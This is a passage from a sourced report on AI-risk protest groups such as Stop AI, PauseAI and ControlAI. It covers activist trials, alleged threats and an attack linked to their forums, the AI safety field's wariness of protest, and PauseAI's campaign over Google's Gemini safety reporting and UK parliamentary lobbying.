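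A judge has to put the necessity defence to the jury only if the defendant has enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept it. Precedents for activists weren't encouraging either. Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes how members of Direct Action Everywhere, which enters farms, have often pleaded necessity when charged with trespass. A Sonoma County jury convicted one of the group's founders in 2023, and the state's Court of Appeal rejected the defence.

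### The verdict

Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes a press conference an hour before the first hearing. About 20 members of Stop AI came, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn blamed the court for giving the group only a few days' notice. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the public campaign group Evitable, urged people to take direct, nonviolent action at once. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail but expected about 30 days.

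On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn of all four charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". It surprised her because Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who had long warned about unchecked AI development, had testified for her. She had hoped to call Altman too, despite the ruling against his subpoena.

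ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report on the case, concludes that the jury did not accept the danger as a justification. It isn't clear whether Begert formally instructed the jurors on necessity, and a guilty verdict doesn't reveal which requirement they thought she had failed to meet. So the trial can't tell us whether twelve ordinary people believed that AI might cause extinction, which was what Stop AI had hoped to find out.

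Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could do 128 hours of community service instead of paying her fines. She began her sentence on 14 August, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), which describes her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already spent time in jail awaiting trial, but Kaufmyn may be the first person sentenced to jail for such a protest.

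The sentence drew attention that the trial had not. Kaufmyn spoke from jail to the American news programme Democracy Now!, which broadcast her statement in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She warned that AI might kill everyone, but spoke more about surveillance, lost jobs and the war in Gaza.

By then Stop AI was shifting its attention from the companies to the city's politicians. Kaufmyn was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, the president of San Francisco's board of supervisors, who had once attended her divorce party. Other activists were still willing to risk arrest. Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

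### November 2025

Stop AI had nearly fallen apart while its members waited for the trial. In the autumn of 2025 they chose a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted to talk about more than extinction. He thought people shut down when they become too scared. Kirchner, who apparently saw this as a retreat from the group's message, walked out of a planning meeting in November.

The account of what happened next comes from Hall and Stop AI, and no court has ruled on it. They say that Kirchner returned and asked for access to the group's money, and that he hit Hall several times in the head when Hall refused. According to Hall, Kirchner also said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him.

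Accounts differ about why he wanted the money. City Journal and Transformer report that Stop AI said he wanted to buy a weapon. KQED quotes the group as saying only that the attack and his statements made it fear he might get one and use it against AI companies' employees. Stop AI warned the police and the companies.

On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Goldman reports that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and murder people. City Journal describes an emergency call about a man making threats near one office and says it was unclear whether he was Kirchner. Members of Stop AI told Morgan they knew of no specific threat. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, Kirchner posted just before the lockdown that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He also missed a court hearing that day, and the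 judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

Kirchner then disappeared, along with his bicycle and camping gear. He had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and friends had believed him. They also described him as dogmatic, under great strain, and consumed by the fear that AI would kill his sister. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him since November, and at the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn asked him on camera to get in touch.

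### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down.

Moreno-Gama had posted on the forums of both protest groups. On 3 December 2025, less than two weeks after the lockdown at OpenAI, he wrote on PauseAI's chat server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many campaigners could have written the same words about a petition, though they look sinister now. PauseAI said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence.

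His question on Stop AI's forum was less ambiguous. According to the group, he introduced himself there several months before the attack and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

Both groups condemned the attack and denied that he had ever been a member. The available evidence supports their denials, since posting on an open forum doesn't make someone a member. But the denials don't settle whether anything he read there influenced him.

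### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can turn to violence when prominent figures keep telling them that everyone is about to die, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence but accuses her of raising the stakes. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made a similar case after the lockdown.

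Some people close to the movement share part of this worry. After Kirchner's disappearance, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked campaigners to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Emile Torres, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, had warned earlier in 2025 that talk of violence might spread among people worried about AI, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. Torres was thinking of the safety community, which Stop AI despised, but the first scare came from Stop AI's founder. Some campaigners had gone well beyond warnings. John Sherman, the podcaster, lost a job at the Center for AI Safety in 2025 after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger.

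Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who attacked machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, so he recommended engaging with groups that oppose AI.

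Lubrano describes what the groups want and do, while Weiss-Blatt is concerned about how their message affects a few vulnerable listeners. Both could be right, because a group can be entirely peaceful and still frighten somebody into violence.

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, makes the opposite claim about those listeners. She told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Meindertsma founded PauseAI partly for a similar reason, to give people something to do other than despair. If Sizemore is right, closing the groups would leave frightened people with fewer nonviolent ways to act, and they would still be frightened because they can read about extinction in the newspapers.

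Kirchner's case doesn't fit her view well, because he had more nonviolent work to do than almost anyone and, by Hall's account, still gave up on nonviolence. It doesn't fully fit Weiss-Blatt's view either, because he broke with the group when it was toning down its message. If Moreno-Gama is guilty, his case shows that a forum's rules can keep out talk of violence without changing the mind of the person who raises it.

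The criminal case against Moreno-Gama could provide better evidence. His messages and reading over several years might show whether he thought about violence before or only after he came across warnings of extinction. His question to Stop AI doesn't show which came first, because he had been on PauseAI's server for two years. Interviews with people who considered violence and decided against it would be just as useful, particularly if some of them credited a protest group with that decision.

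Counting attacks is much less promising, because they are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 100,000 frightened people would attempt serious violence in a given year, and that joining a campaign's forum doubled that rate. Among 2,000 people, roughly the size of PauseAI's server, the chance of at least one attack in three years would be about 6 percent without the effect and 11 percent with it, so a single attack would be weak evidence either way. Researchers would have to follow about a million people for a year to expect ten attacks without the effect and twenty with it. They would also have to allow for the chance that troubled people are more likely to join.

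Even if the causes were clear, people could still disagree about responsibility, partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than a rare attack would. If it isn't, campaigners are frightening people needlessly. Either way, campaigners can warn about extinction without naming a year or calling for arson. Stop AI had begun to change its tone before the attack on Altman's home. At a vigil outside City Hall at the end of 2025, its members prayed for the protection of every human life, including those of people who work at AI companies.

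## Why did established AI safety organisations keep their distance?

The research institutes, policy groups and funders that had worked on AI risk before 2023 mostly stayed away from the protest groups. One of several reasons was that, long before the attack on Altman's home, people in the AI safety field worried that somebody would do something reckless in the cause's name and discredit them all.

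The organisations rarely published their reasons. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, notes that many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. The best record is a set of arguments between individuals: the EA Forum's debate in September 2023, a dialogue between Elmore and Rob Miles soon afterwards, and a forum thread from late 2024 that asked for criticisms of PauseAI. Few of these people spoke for an employer, so it is easier to tell what people in the field thought than why any one institution acted as it did.

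### Would everyone pay for one group's behaviour?

From April 2023, people kept telling Elmore that protesters' actions would reflect on everyone working on AI risk. AI companies might stop cooperating with safety researchers, and clumsy newcomers might damage relationships in Washington. In the September debate, somebody asked whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed the extinction statement in May if protests had begun six months earlier. Nobody can know, but it was a good question, because the statement was one of the field's greatest successes and depended on the goodwill of people the protesters would have targeted.

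Elmore replied that she seldom heard this fear in animal advocacy, where radical vegans seemed to make it easier for "the reasonable ones" to be heard. She also thought that as more people formed their own opinions about AI, the behaviour of a few campaigners would matter less.

Others remembered animal advocacy differently. One person had campaigned for years to ban fur farming, and even sympathetic acquaintances often said they disliked "our" tactics, meaning throwing paint on fur coats and letting animals out of cages. The campaigner's organisation had never done either. Some experimental evidence also supports the critics. Researchers ran six experiments in which people read about protests. Extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, lowered support for the movement in all six and for its central cause in five. This counts against Stop AI's blockades much more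 than PauseAI's lawful marches. The researchers also accepted that extreme tactics can still bring attention and pressure.

The critics were right that people would confuse the groups, and some critics confused them too. In the 2024 thread, one critic complained that an "abysmal" press release made PauseAI sound like cranks, but another reader pointed out that the release came from Stop AI.

A much more serious test came in April 2026, when somebody attacked Altman's home while Elmore was travelling to Washington for PauseAI US's conference. She faced questions about the suspect when she landed, and told Goldman that she felt "really smeared" by the connection. The volunteers still met congressional staff over the following days, but staff meet constituents all the time, so this is weak evidence about access to a minister or a chief executive. Most of the known damage has been to the protest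 groups themselves. It is hard to find a case of a company cutting off a safety institute because of somebody else's protest, though a company that quietly stopped returning calls would leave little trace.

### An issue that was going well

In the autumn of 2023, the politics of AI risk looked surprisingly healthy. One participant in the debate cited sensible, bipartisan discussions in Congress, the British summit, and a speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, raised extinction risk. The participant felt "a bit protective" of that progress and feared that protests would make the subject more adversarial.

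A safety researcher who argued for a conditional pause in the same debate gave a reason to expect this: campaigners can hardly reach much of the public without becoming controversial, and once an issue is controversial, governments may be unable to take steps they would otherwise have taken quietly.

Elmore agreed that politicisation was the biggest danger. Her worst fear was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents would start to dislike the idea overnight. But she thought AI would become political whatever the safety field did, and that if the field kept quiet, voters would hear only from companies and politicians. She hoped a coalition of very different people would be harder to identify with one party.

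She was right that silence offered little protection. Within weeks of the debate, journalists reported that the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created, was paying the salaries of technology fellows in key Senate offices. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Critics feared that this network would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies. So seeking influence from inside government had become controversial too, partly because it was done quietly. Open Philanthropy has also acknowledged that most people in AI policy are personally left of centre, and it called work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected.

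Elmore's fear didn't come true in the form she imagined. By late 2024, one forum critic described the incoming Trump administration as extremely hostile to talk of doom and inclined to see an arms race as something to win. But concern about AI hasn't become confined to one party. The evaluation bill that PauseAI US supports has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, although the bill to ban superintelligence came from the left. The protest groups probably had little influence on these positions because they were so small when the positions formed.

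### Looking good and doing good

The researcher who wanted a conditional pause worried most that public pressure would lead AI companies to put their effort into safety work that the public could recognise. In the researcher's view, the best alignment work happened inside those companies and was technical, detailed and hard to explain. At worst, the researcher thought, compliance and public relations departments would replace the safety teams.

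Governments might make similar mistakes. The researcher suggested that environmental campaigns had led to paper bags, bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power, none of which obviously helped the environment much. In AI, the public might become hostile to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. If regulators then made the method very burdensome, companies might turn to systems that improve themselves automatically, which the researcher expected to be much more dangerous.

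The researcher conceded that public pressure would get more done, and called this a "huge advantage". The disagreement was about whether it would lead to the right changes. Persuading companies and policymakers directly already seemed to be working, and public pressure might put that progress at risk.

Elmore answered that companies had little reason apart from kindness to do what the safety field wanted. The Alignment Research Center, which tested models for dangerous abilities, had to worry that a company might deny it access. She thought companies under enough public pressure might beg for such tests to get the government to leave them alone.

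The researcher had cited OpenAI's Superalignment project, a commitment to work out how to control superintelligent systems, as a sign that the company cared at least a bit about safety. In May 2024 both its leaders resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August at least eight more researchers had left, including one of OpenAI's founders (Fortune, 2024). Two years later a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026).

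These resignations badly weaken the idea that safety work was secure inside the companies as long as the public stayed out of it. Commercial pressure was doing the kind of harm the researcher expected from protests. But public pressure could still make things worse, because a company that neglects safety to please customers may be just as willing to please voters with measures that only appear to improve safety.

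Another disagreement was over which companies to protest against. The researcher disliked the early protests because they singled out the most safety-conscious developers, and was glad when Elmore chose Meta. Since then, activists have often targeted Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic again. People who think it matters a great deal which company builds the first superhuman system will see this as punishing the careful developers, while people who think any such system would be fatal will see reason to protest against even a careful company if it is among the leaders.

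### "Careful Now"

Rob Miles, who had been explaining AI safety on YouTube for years, took a sign that read "Careful Now" to Elmore's protest outside Meta in September 2023. He couldn't think of anything else that he fully endorsed and that would fit on a sign. Soon afterwards jacobjacob, a user of the online forum LessWrong, brought Miles and Elmore together for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which is probably the most candid record of why people in the field found protest so uncomfortable.

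Miles said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy when he saw at least a 20 percent chance that it would make things worse. During the conversation he came to agree that pausing was better than not pausing, but he still doubted whether campaigning for a pause would improve the world, because politics is chaotic and people who try to influence it get little feedback.

He also admitted to a gut feeling that "advocacy is dumb". He compared careful thinking to making semiconductors in a clean room, with masks and filtered air, and politics to mud wrestling. He mainly feared deceiving himself. Somebody chooses a phrase because it is persuasive, forgets why, and ends up believing it. Speaking confidently in public also makes it more painful to notice a mistake. Miles didn't think people could avoid this by keeping separate standards for politics, because he didn't trust human minds to keep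 them separate.

Elmore said this hurt her feelings, because she wanted to be accurate too. She thought a slogan could be less specific than an essay without being less true. A passer-by who reads "Pause AI" learns that AI is dangerous and that people can support a solution, and doesn't need to know how the policy would work. She thought people in Miles's circle were too afraid that a little politics would permanently ruin their judgement. Some had warned her that protesting might corrupt her because it was too much fun, but she told Miles it had not been fun at all.

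Two of her own stories partly support Miles, though. She had thought "Meta, don't share your model weights" was a simple message, but it confused many people, and somebody online took it to imply that foreigners couldn't build equally powerful models. One organiser of the next protest had also told her he wasn't sure a pause was a good idea, but was more confident that campaigning for one was. His position is coherent, since demanding a pause can make milder rules easier to pass, but it is uncomfortably close to what Miles was worried about.

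Miles came to suspect that his community's refusal to think seriously about advocacy was a failure of rationality, though he wasn't fully convinced. He suggested that this attitude may have been necessary fifteen years earlier, when hardly anybody took the danger seriously, but that it may have left the field's leaders badly prepared for a time when the public did. He still didn't want to campaign himself, but he wanted somebody to.

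Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried about how the movement as a whole was thinking. He believed that its focus on technical alignment had helped it, but that some people were now turning away from this work because they considered technical progress hopeless. He called this unreasonable, since people have often dramatically underestimated how quickly scientific knowledge would grow.

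In the 2024 thread, a critic accused PauseAI's protesters of calling Altman and Dario Amodei evil. The video the critic linked as evidence showed the protesters chanting that Amodei and Demis Hassabis were "reckless" and that various companies "suck". When somebody pointed out that it didn't show them calling Altman or Amodei evil, the critic admitted to possibly misremembering but claimed to be "directionally correct".

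### Professionals and amateurs

Another anonymous critic in that thread compared AI policy to a professional football match. The team has trained together and is scoring goals when somebody from a casual league wanders onto the pitch to help. The professionals must then spend energy guarding against their new teammate's mistakes. A PauseAI supporter replied that the professionals had no strikers and that many were throwing the match for money. The critic said this was completely false but they couldn't say more, and the supporter answered that this was part of the problem.

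Policy work often depends on confidential conversations, so insiders may have successes they can't describe. Outsiders then have to take those successes on trust from the people who are asking them to stay away.

The same critic doubted that PauseAI US was meeting the right congressional offices or the right staff, and thought donors would achieve more by funding two experienced, well-connected people than a group of junior ones. A year earlier, Elmore had responded to a similar worry by saying that the newcomers were mostly where Washington's AI insiders had been about five years before, and would probably catch up. She also pointed out that campaigning could draw in people who, like her, would not otherwise be working on AI safety.

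Grassroots groups may have had few professional advocates to get in the way of. One advocate estimated that fewer than 60 people worked full-time on AI governance advocacy in the United States and urged the field to move many of its academic researchers into that work.

The professionals also seem to have been too pessimistic about what politicians would listen to. According to the person behind ControlAI's lobbying plan, many experts warned that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and some recommended discussing current problems instead. ControlAI ignored this advice, and in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, with 112 supporting its campaign. A sceptic objected that only 35 of these supporters were members of the House of Commons, and that signing a statement is easy. That is a fair point about how much influence the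 campaign had, but the experts had warned that merely raising the subject would fail.

### The counter-charge

Activists thought established organisations were cautious because the AI safety field had become too dependent on the companies it was supposed to be worried about.

In 2023 Elmore warned that people who spend their time around the AI industry, or rely on it for a salary, may adopt its view that only its own technology can make AI safe. She was also confused that the AI safety community was not out on the streets, because she expected that of people who believed they had learned of a danger to the whole world. Similarly, she complained that safety researchers gave the public a misleading impression of the danger by working at AI companies.

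When jacobjacob asked what was preventing advocacy, Elmore guessed that people feared for their job prospects, though she had "no idea" whether they were right to. Miles accepted that some people might need to keep their access, but to him this excuse sounded like "straightforward cowardice".

Elmore's language became harsher over time. During the 2023 debate, she wrote that hostility sometimes works where nothing else does, though she ruled out violence. A participant feared that she would lose patience with considerate advocacy far too quickly. By June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she was accusing effective altruism of a "serious courage problem" and many of its members of caring more about belonging to a technological elite than about what happened to the world.

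She later discussed publicly shaming people who join AI companies with the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Her targets included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Shapira himself. Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for a worldwide halt, which suggests that she no longer objected only to dependence on AI companies. Shapira challenged her habit of psychoanalysing people she disagreed with but credited her with a record of raising uncomfortable truths.

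There is some evidence of dependence. One observer of the field's funding had the impression that Open Philanthropy's grantees could criticise OpenAI freely once relations with the company had collapsed, but that telling Anthropic to stop its work was still somewhat risky. If people objected only to public confrontation, it shouldn't matter much which company was being confronted. But this was one person's impression, and many forum users with no obvious stake in an AI company made the same arguments against protest as those who had one. Such dependence may explain why some people found the case against protest convenient, but it doesn't show that the case was wrong.

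### Open quarrels

Stop AI was the rudest of the groups in its dealings with the AI safety field. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at Effective Altruism Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference, while Neil Buddy Shah was speaking. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. According to Transformer, the protester called him a murderer and insulted the audience with obscenities. Two months later a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. If the aim was to win over people who already feared AI, either interruption seems unlikely to have helped.

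ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* makes a similar accusation in much more detail, calling Open Philanthropy's approach undemocratic because it concentrates influence over AI among people the funder trusts. It recounts how Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in exchange for a seat on its board for Holden Karnofsky, and says that as this influence faded, Karnofsky helped with the founding of Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, her brother Dario is its chief executive, and Karnofsky has since joined the company. ControlAI also objects to the funder's support for groups that place advisers in government.

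These ties don't prove that Open Philanthropy refused to fund protests in order to protect Anthropic, since Karnofsky's early doubts about publicity might have led it to refuse anyway. But activists who protest outside Anthropic understandably distrust a funder so close to its leaders. Transformer, which reports on the dispute, discloses that its own main source of money is the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving.

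ControlAI's second complaint was about honesty. It pointed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential technical paper by Dario Amodei, the researcher Paul Christiano and others. The paper never mentions extinction, though Amodei and Christiano had discussed the risk at length in less public places. The originator of ControlAI's plan later argued that the field keeps producing respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction. An investor can fund Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team or an organisation that tests models, and a policy expert can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction.

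Critics answered that ControlAI had not shown its own method to be better. One picked at random five of the MPs who had signed its statement, searched for what they had said about AI, and found only one speech about superintelligence. The speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour and is the kind of organisation ControlAI had dismissed. Another critic accused ControlAI of misleading people itself by exaggerating the harm from deepfakes in an earlier campaign. The plan's originator denied this.

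The Center for AI Safety came closest to bringing an activist into an established organisation. In 2025 it hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement. In the announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, Sherman complained that the conversation had been "hidden from the public" for too long, and the centre said it wanted people to discuss AI risk at the kitchen table. It soon parted ways with him over his remark about burning down AI labs.

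Sherman's remark may have been a prediction rather than a recommendation. On the EA Forum, dirk understood him to mean that members of the public would try to destroy the labs if they grasped how great the danger was. dirk accused the centre of giving in to a pressure campaign. Someone else thought the centre should not have hired him if it was going to fire him for that. Sherman had been recording a public podcast since 2023, so his style can't have come as a surprise.

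In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Meta and the share-trading company Robinhood, as its head of public engagement. Her job is to turn research into stories that move people outside the technical community. By then the centre agreed with activists that the public mattered, but it chose a communications professional to address them.

### Where the distance closed

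In 2023 Rob Miles described himself as "not a person who goes to protests", though he had just been to one. In June 2025 he spoke at PauseAI's first training conference in London. Connor Leahy of ControlAI also spoke there, as did David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who later founded Evitable. Stuart Russell joined PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 and later testified for Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI.

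These people had reputations to lose, but joining activists doesn't seem to have shut them out of official circles. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an account of a 2026 march in San Francisco, was written by someone who had appeared twice before the Canadian parliament earlier that year. But professors may be freer than most to join activists, because they don't need a company's permission to do their work and a university is unlikely to dismiss them for protesting.

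MIRI moved further towards the grassroots groups than any other established organisation. ControlAI acknowledges that Yudkowsky, who once favoured a private approach, now puts public awareness at the centre of his work at MIRI. A MIRI employee who joined PauseAI US in Washington in April 2026 had expected to disagree with the group more, after seeing how its supporters argued online. The employee was uneasy about its fondness for public confrontation but found little to object to in what it taught its volunteers.

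Some people changed their minds after looking at evidence. In 2024, one donor listed several reasons not to give to PauseAI, including that even peaceful protests might backfire. After reading the best studies they could find, the donor concluded that this worry was mistaken and that PauseAI's tactics matched those that had worked elsewhere. The donor had already planned to give, so the studies did not change that decision, but this was the kind of checking Miles had asked for.

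### Who has not moved?

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have funded the protest groups, and few safety researchers at AI companies have publicly joined them. Organisations that test models have a sensible reason to stay away, because they rely on developers for access to the models and might lose it if they joined a march against them. This reason doesn't apply in the same way to funders or think tanks.

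Part of the remaining distance comes from a disagreement about research. PauseAI US tells its volunteers that it doesn't work with AI companies and only "cautiously" supports some technical safety work. When the MIRI employee reported this, one reader called such caution "insane". The reader argued that so many developers see no danger that somebody will build advanced AI unless governments agree to stop it, even if a few worried people leave the field, and so finding out how to make such systems safe should come first. The employee answered that some work labelled as safety mainly makes AI more capable or relies too heavily on the companies for access, and that safety research was unlikely to catch up in time.

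The disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance and how much researchers can learn before it does, so better manners on either side won't settle it. But some of the distance is only public, as PauseAI UK's anonymous donors show.

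## Have the protests and lobbying changed anything?

The groups have so far failed to win their main demand. No government has paused frontier AI, and no leading company has stopped training stronger models because protesters asked it to. OpenAI's partial halt in the summer of 2026 followed a security incident, not a protest. Smaller effects are harder to judge, but PauseAI's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind is the most likely to have had one.

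### The missing safety report

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Nine days later, a Google executive said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow the full launch. By then Google had already given the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people according to TIME.

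Journalists raised the issue before the protesters did. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had gone back on a similar pledge made at the White House in 2023. A week later Google published an eight-page document with a brief section on safety, and on 28 April it added 17 pages of test results, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. So Google had published most of the missing material two months before PauseAI protested.

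PauseAI gathered outside DeepMind's London office on 30 June. *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI's announcement, claimed that there had been "no external evaluation" when the model came out. That was probably too strong, since Google later named three outside firms that had tested the model, though it is unclear whether they did so before the release. The complaint about secrecy was better founded, because Google had promised to disclose whether governments took part in testing but would not answer when Fortune asked. Google has always denied breaking its commitments, and phrases in them such as "as appropriate" give it some room to deny it.

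Nothing suggests Google responded to the protest itself. Over the summer PauseAI's volunteers emailed politicians, and on 29 August PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which repeated the protest's three demands word for word. The 63 signatories included a former defence secretary and the Bishop of Oxford, who compared Google to a carmaker asking the public to report when the brakes fail.

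Only 14 of the 63 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. Another 22 were peers or bishops, and 27 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. This was still a considerable achievement for a group with one main organiser, and it probably owed more to the emails than to the protest.

### Did the letter change what Google did?

PauseAI UK gave the letter to TIME before publishing it, and TIME's reporter asked Google the unanswered question again. This time Google replied that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but only after releasing it to the public. It also named the three outside firms: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

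Google's answer is the best-supported effect of the campaign. The company had avoided the question in the spring and answered it when a magazine was about to report that 60 politicians were asking. A persistent journalist might have got the same answer without a letter, but Fortune had already tried and failed.

*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced on 18 November that the institute had received early access to Gemini 3, Google's next major model. PauseAI UK cites this in its account of its achievements and notes that it came a couple of months after the letter, but does not claim to have caused it. The letter's signatories had not asked for early access. The table compares what they asked for with what Google did when it released Gemini 3.

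| Demand | Google's conduct with Gemini 3 |
|---|---|
| Count any publicly accessible model as deployed | Published safety results at once, although it called the release a preview; announced no general definition |
| Set a timetable for safety reports on all future models | Published this report on time; announced no timetable for later ones |
| For each model, name the governments and outside groups that test it, and say when | Named the institute and the same three firms; gave no dates |

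Google had improved on all three points but made no promise about later models. A reviewer in the newsletter thezvi welcomed the prompt publication of safety results but was disappointed by how little Google had disclosed about outside testing. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the work of "specialist independent groups" without naming them, so readers had to find the names in the launch announcement.

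The early access may have other explanations. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023. If the institute had usually seen models before release, Gemini 3 was a return to normal after a lapse with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google and the institute also signed a wider research agreement on 11 December, three weeks after Gemini 3 came out. Such agreements usually take months to negotiate, so officials were probably already talking to Google while it was preparing the model.

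Google's rivals had also set an example. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI had the UK institute test GPT-5 and that Anthropic gave it an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Unlike Google, neither company had received a letter from 63 politicians. Google reported giving unnamed outsiders early access to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated May 2025, before PauseAI's protest.

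In the summer of 2025 Google also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires qualified outside evaluators to assess a company's models, with some exceptions. The code could explain more outside testing in general, but not why Google chose a British institute. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also already triggered one of Google's internal warnings about hacking ability, which gave the company a technical reason to take extra care.

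The campaign may have added to these pressures, particularly as Google had just been forced to admit in print that the institute got the previous model late. But Google could easily have given the institute early access without it. The most useful evidence would be the date Google agreed to share Gemini 3. If it agreed before late August, the letter can't have caused that decision. It would also help to know whether the institute had tested earlier Gemini models before their release.

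Even if the campaign deserves full credit for the concession, Google gave up little, since it could let a few testers in early and still release its model on schedule. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build or use AI systems. It found that success was often partial or reversible, and that it depended partly on how much a concession would burden the institution and whether the institution had an alternative. The paper therefore advises campaigners to keep up the pressure after a win. Because it chose well-documented cases, it can't show how often such campaigns succeed. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, drew a similar lesson from the Google affair, telling TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and calling for real regulation.

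### Parliament and the bills

The letter also gave PauseAI UK a list of sympathetic politicians. The group proposed a debate on AI safety, which the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, on 10 December 2025. In the transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2025), Mohamed thanks Miller and his colleague Jonathan Bostock and urges MPs to read PauseAI's briefing. PauseAI UK believes that three MPs used its notes in their speeches. Two of the three, including Mohamed, had signed the August letter.

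The group clearly influenced what some MPs said. Mohamed warned that AI might end the human species and called for an AI bill and perhaps a dedicated select committee, but he didn't ask for a pause. Other MPs had only three minutes each and raised their own concerns, such as errors in machine-generated sign language and LinkedIn showing women's posts to fewer people.

MPs cannot call a vote at the end of a Westminster Hall debate. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told MPs that the technology secretary had promised legislation where it was needed but had not committed to an AI bill. In May 2026 an MP was still asking ministers where the bill was. According to the exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government replied that it had carried out 75 percent of its plan for AI opportunities.

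On 29 January 2026, Parliament came closer to discussing a pause when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He opened by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI's staff had also attended Mohamed's debate, where another MP pointed them out in the public gallery. Because two groups were lobbying the same politicians, it is hard to tell which persuaded anyone, but ControlAI seems to have done more to get the moratorium itself debated.

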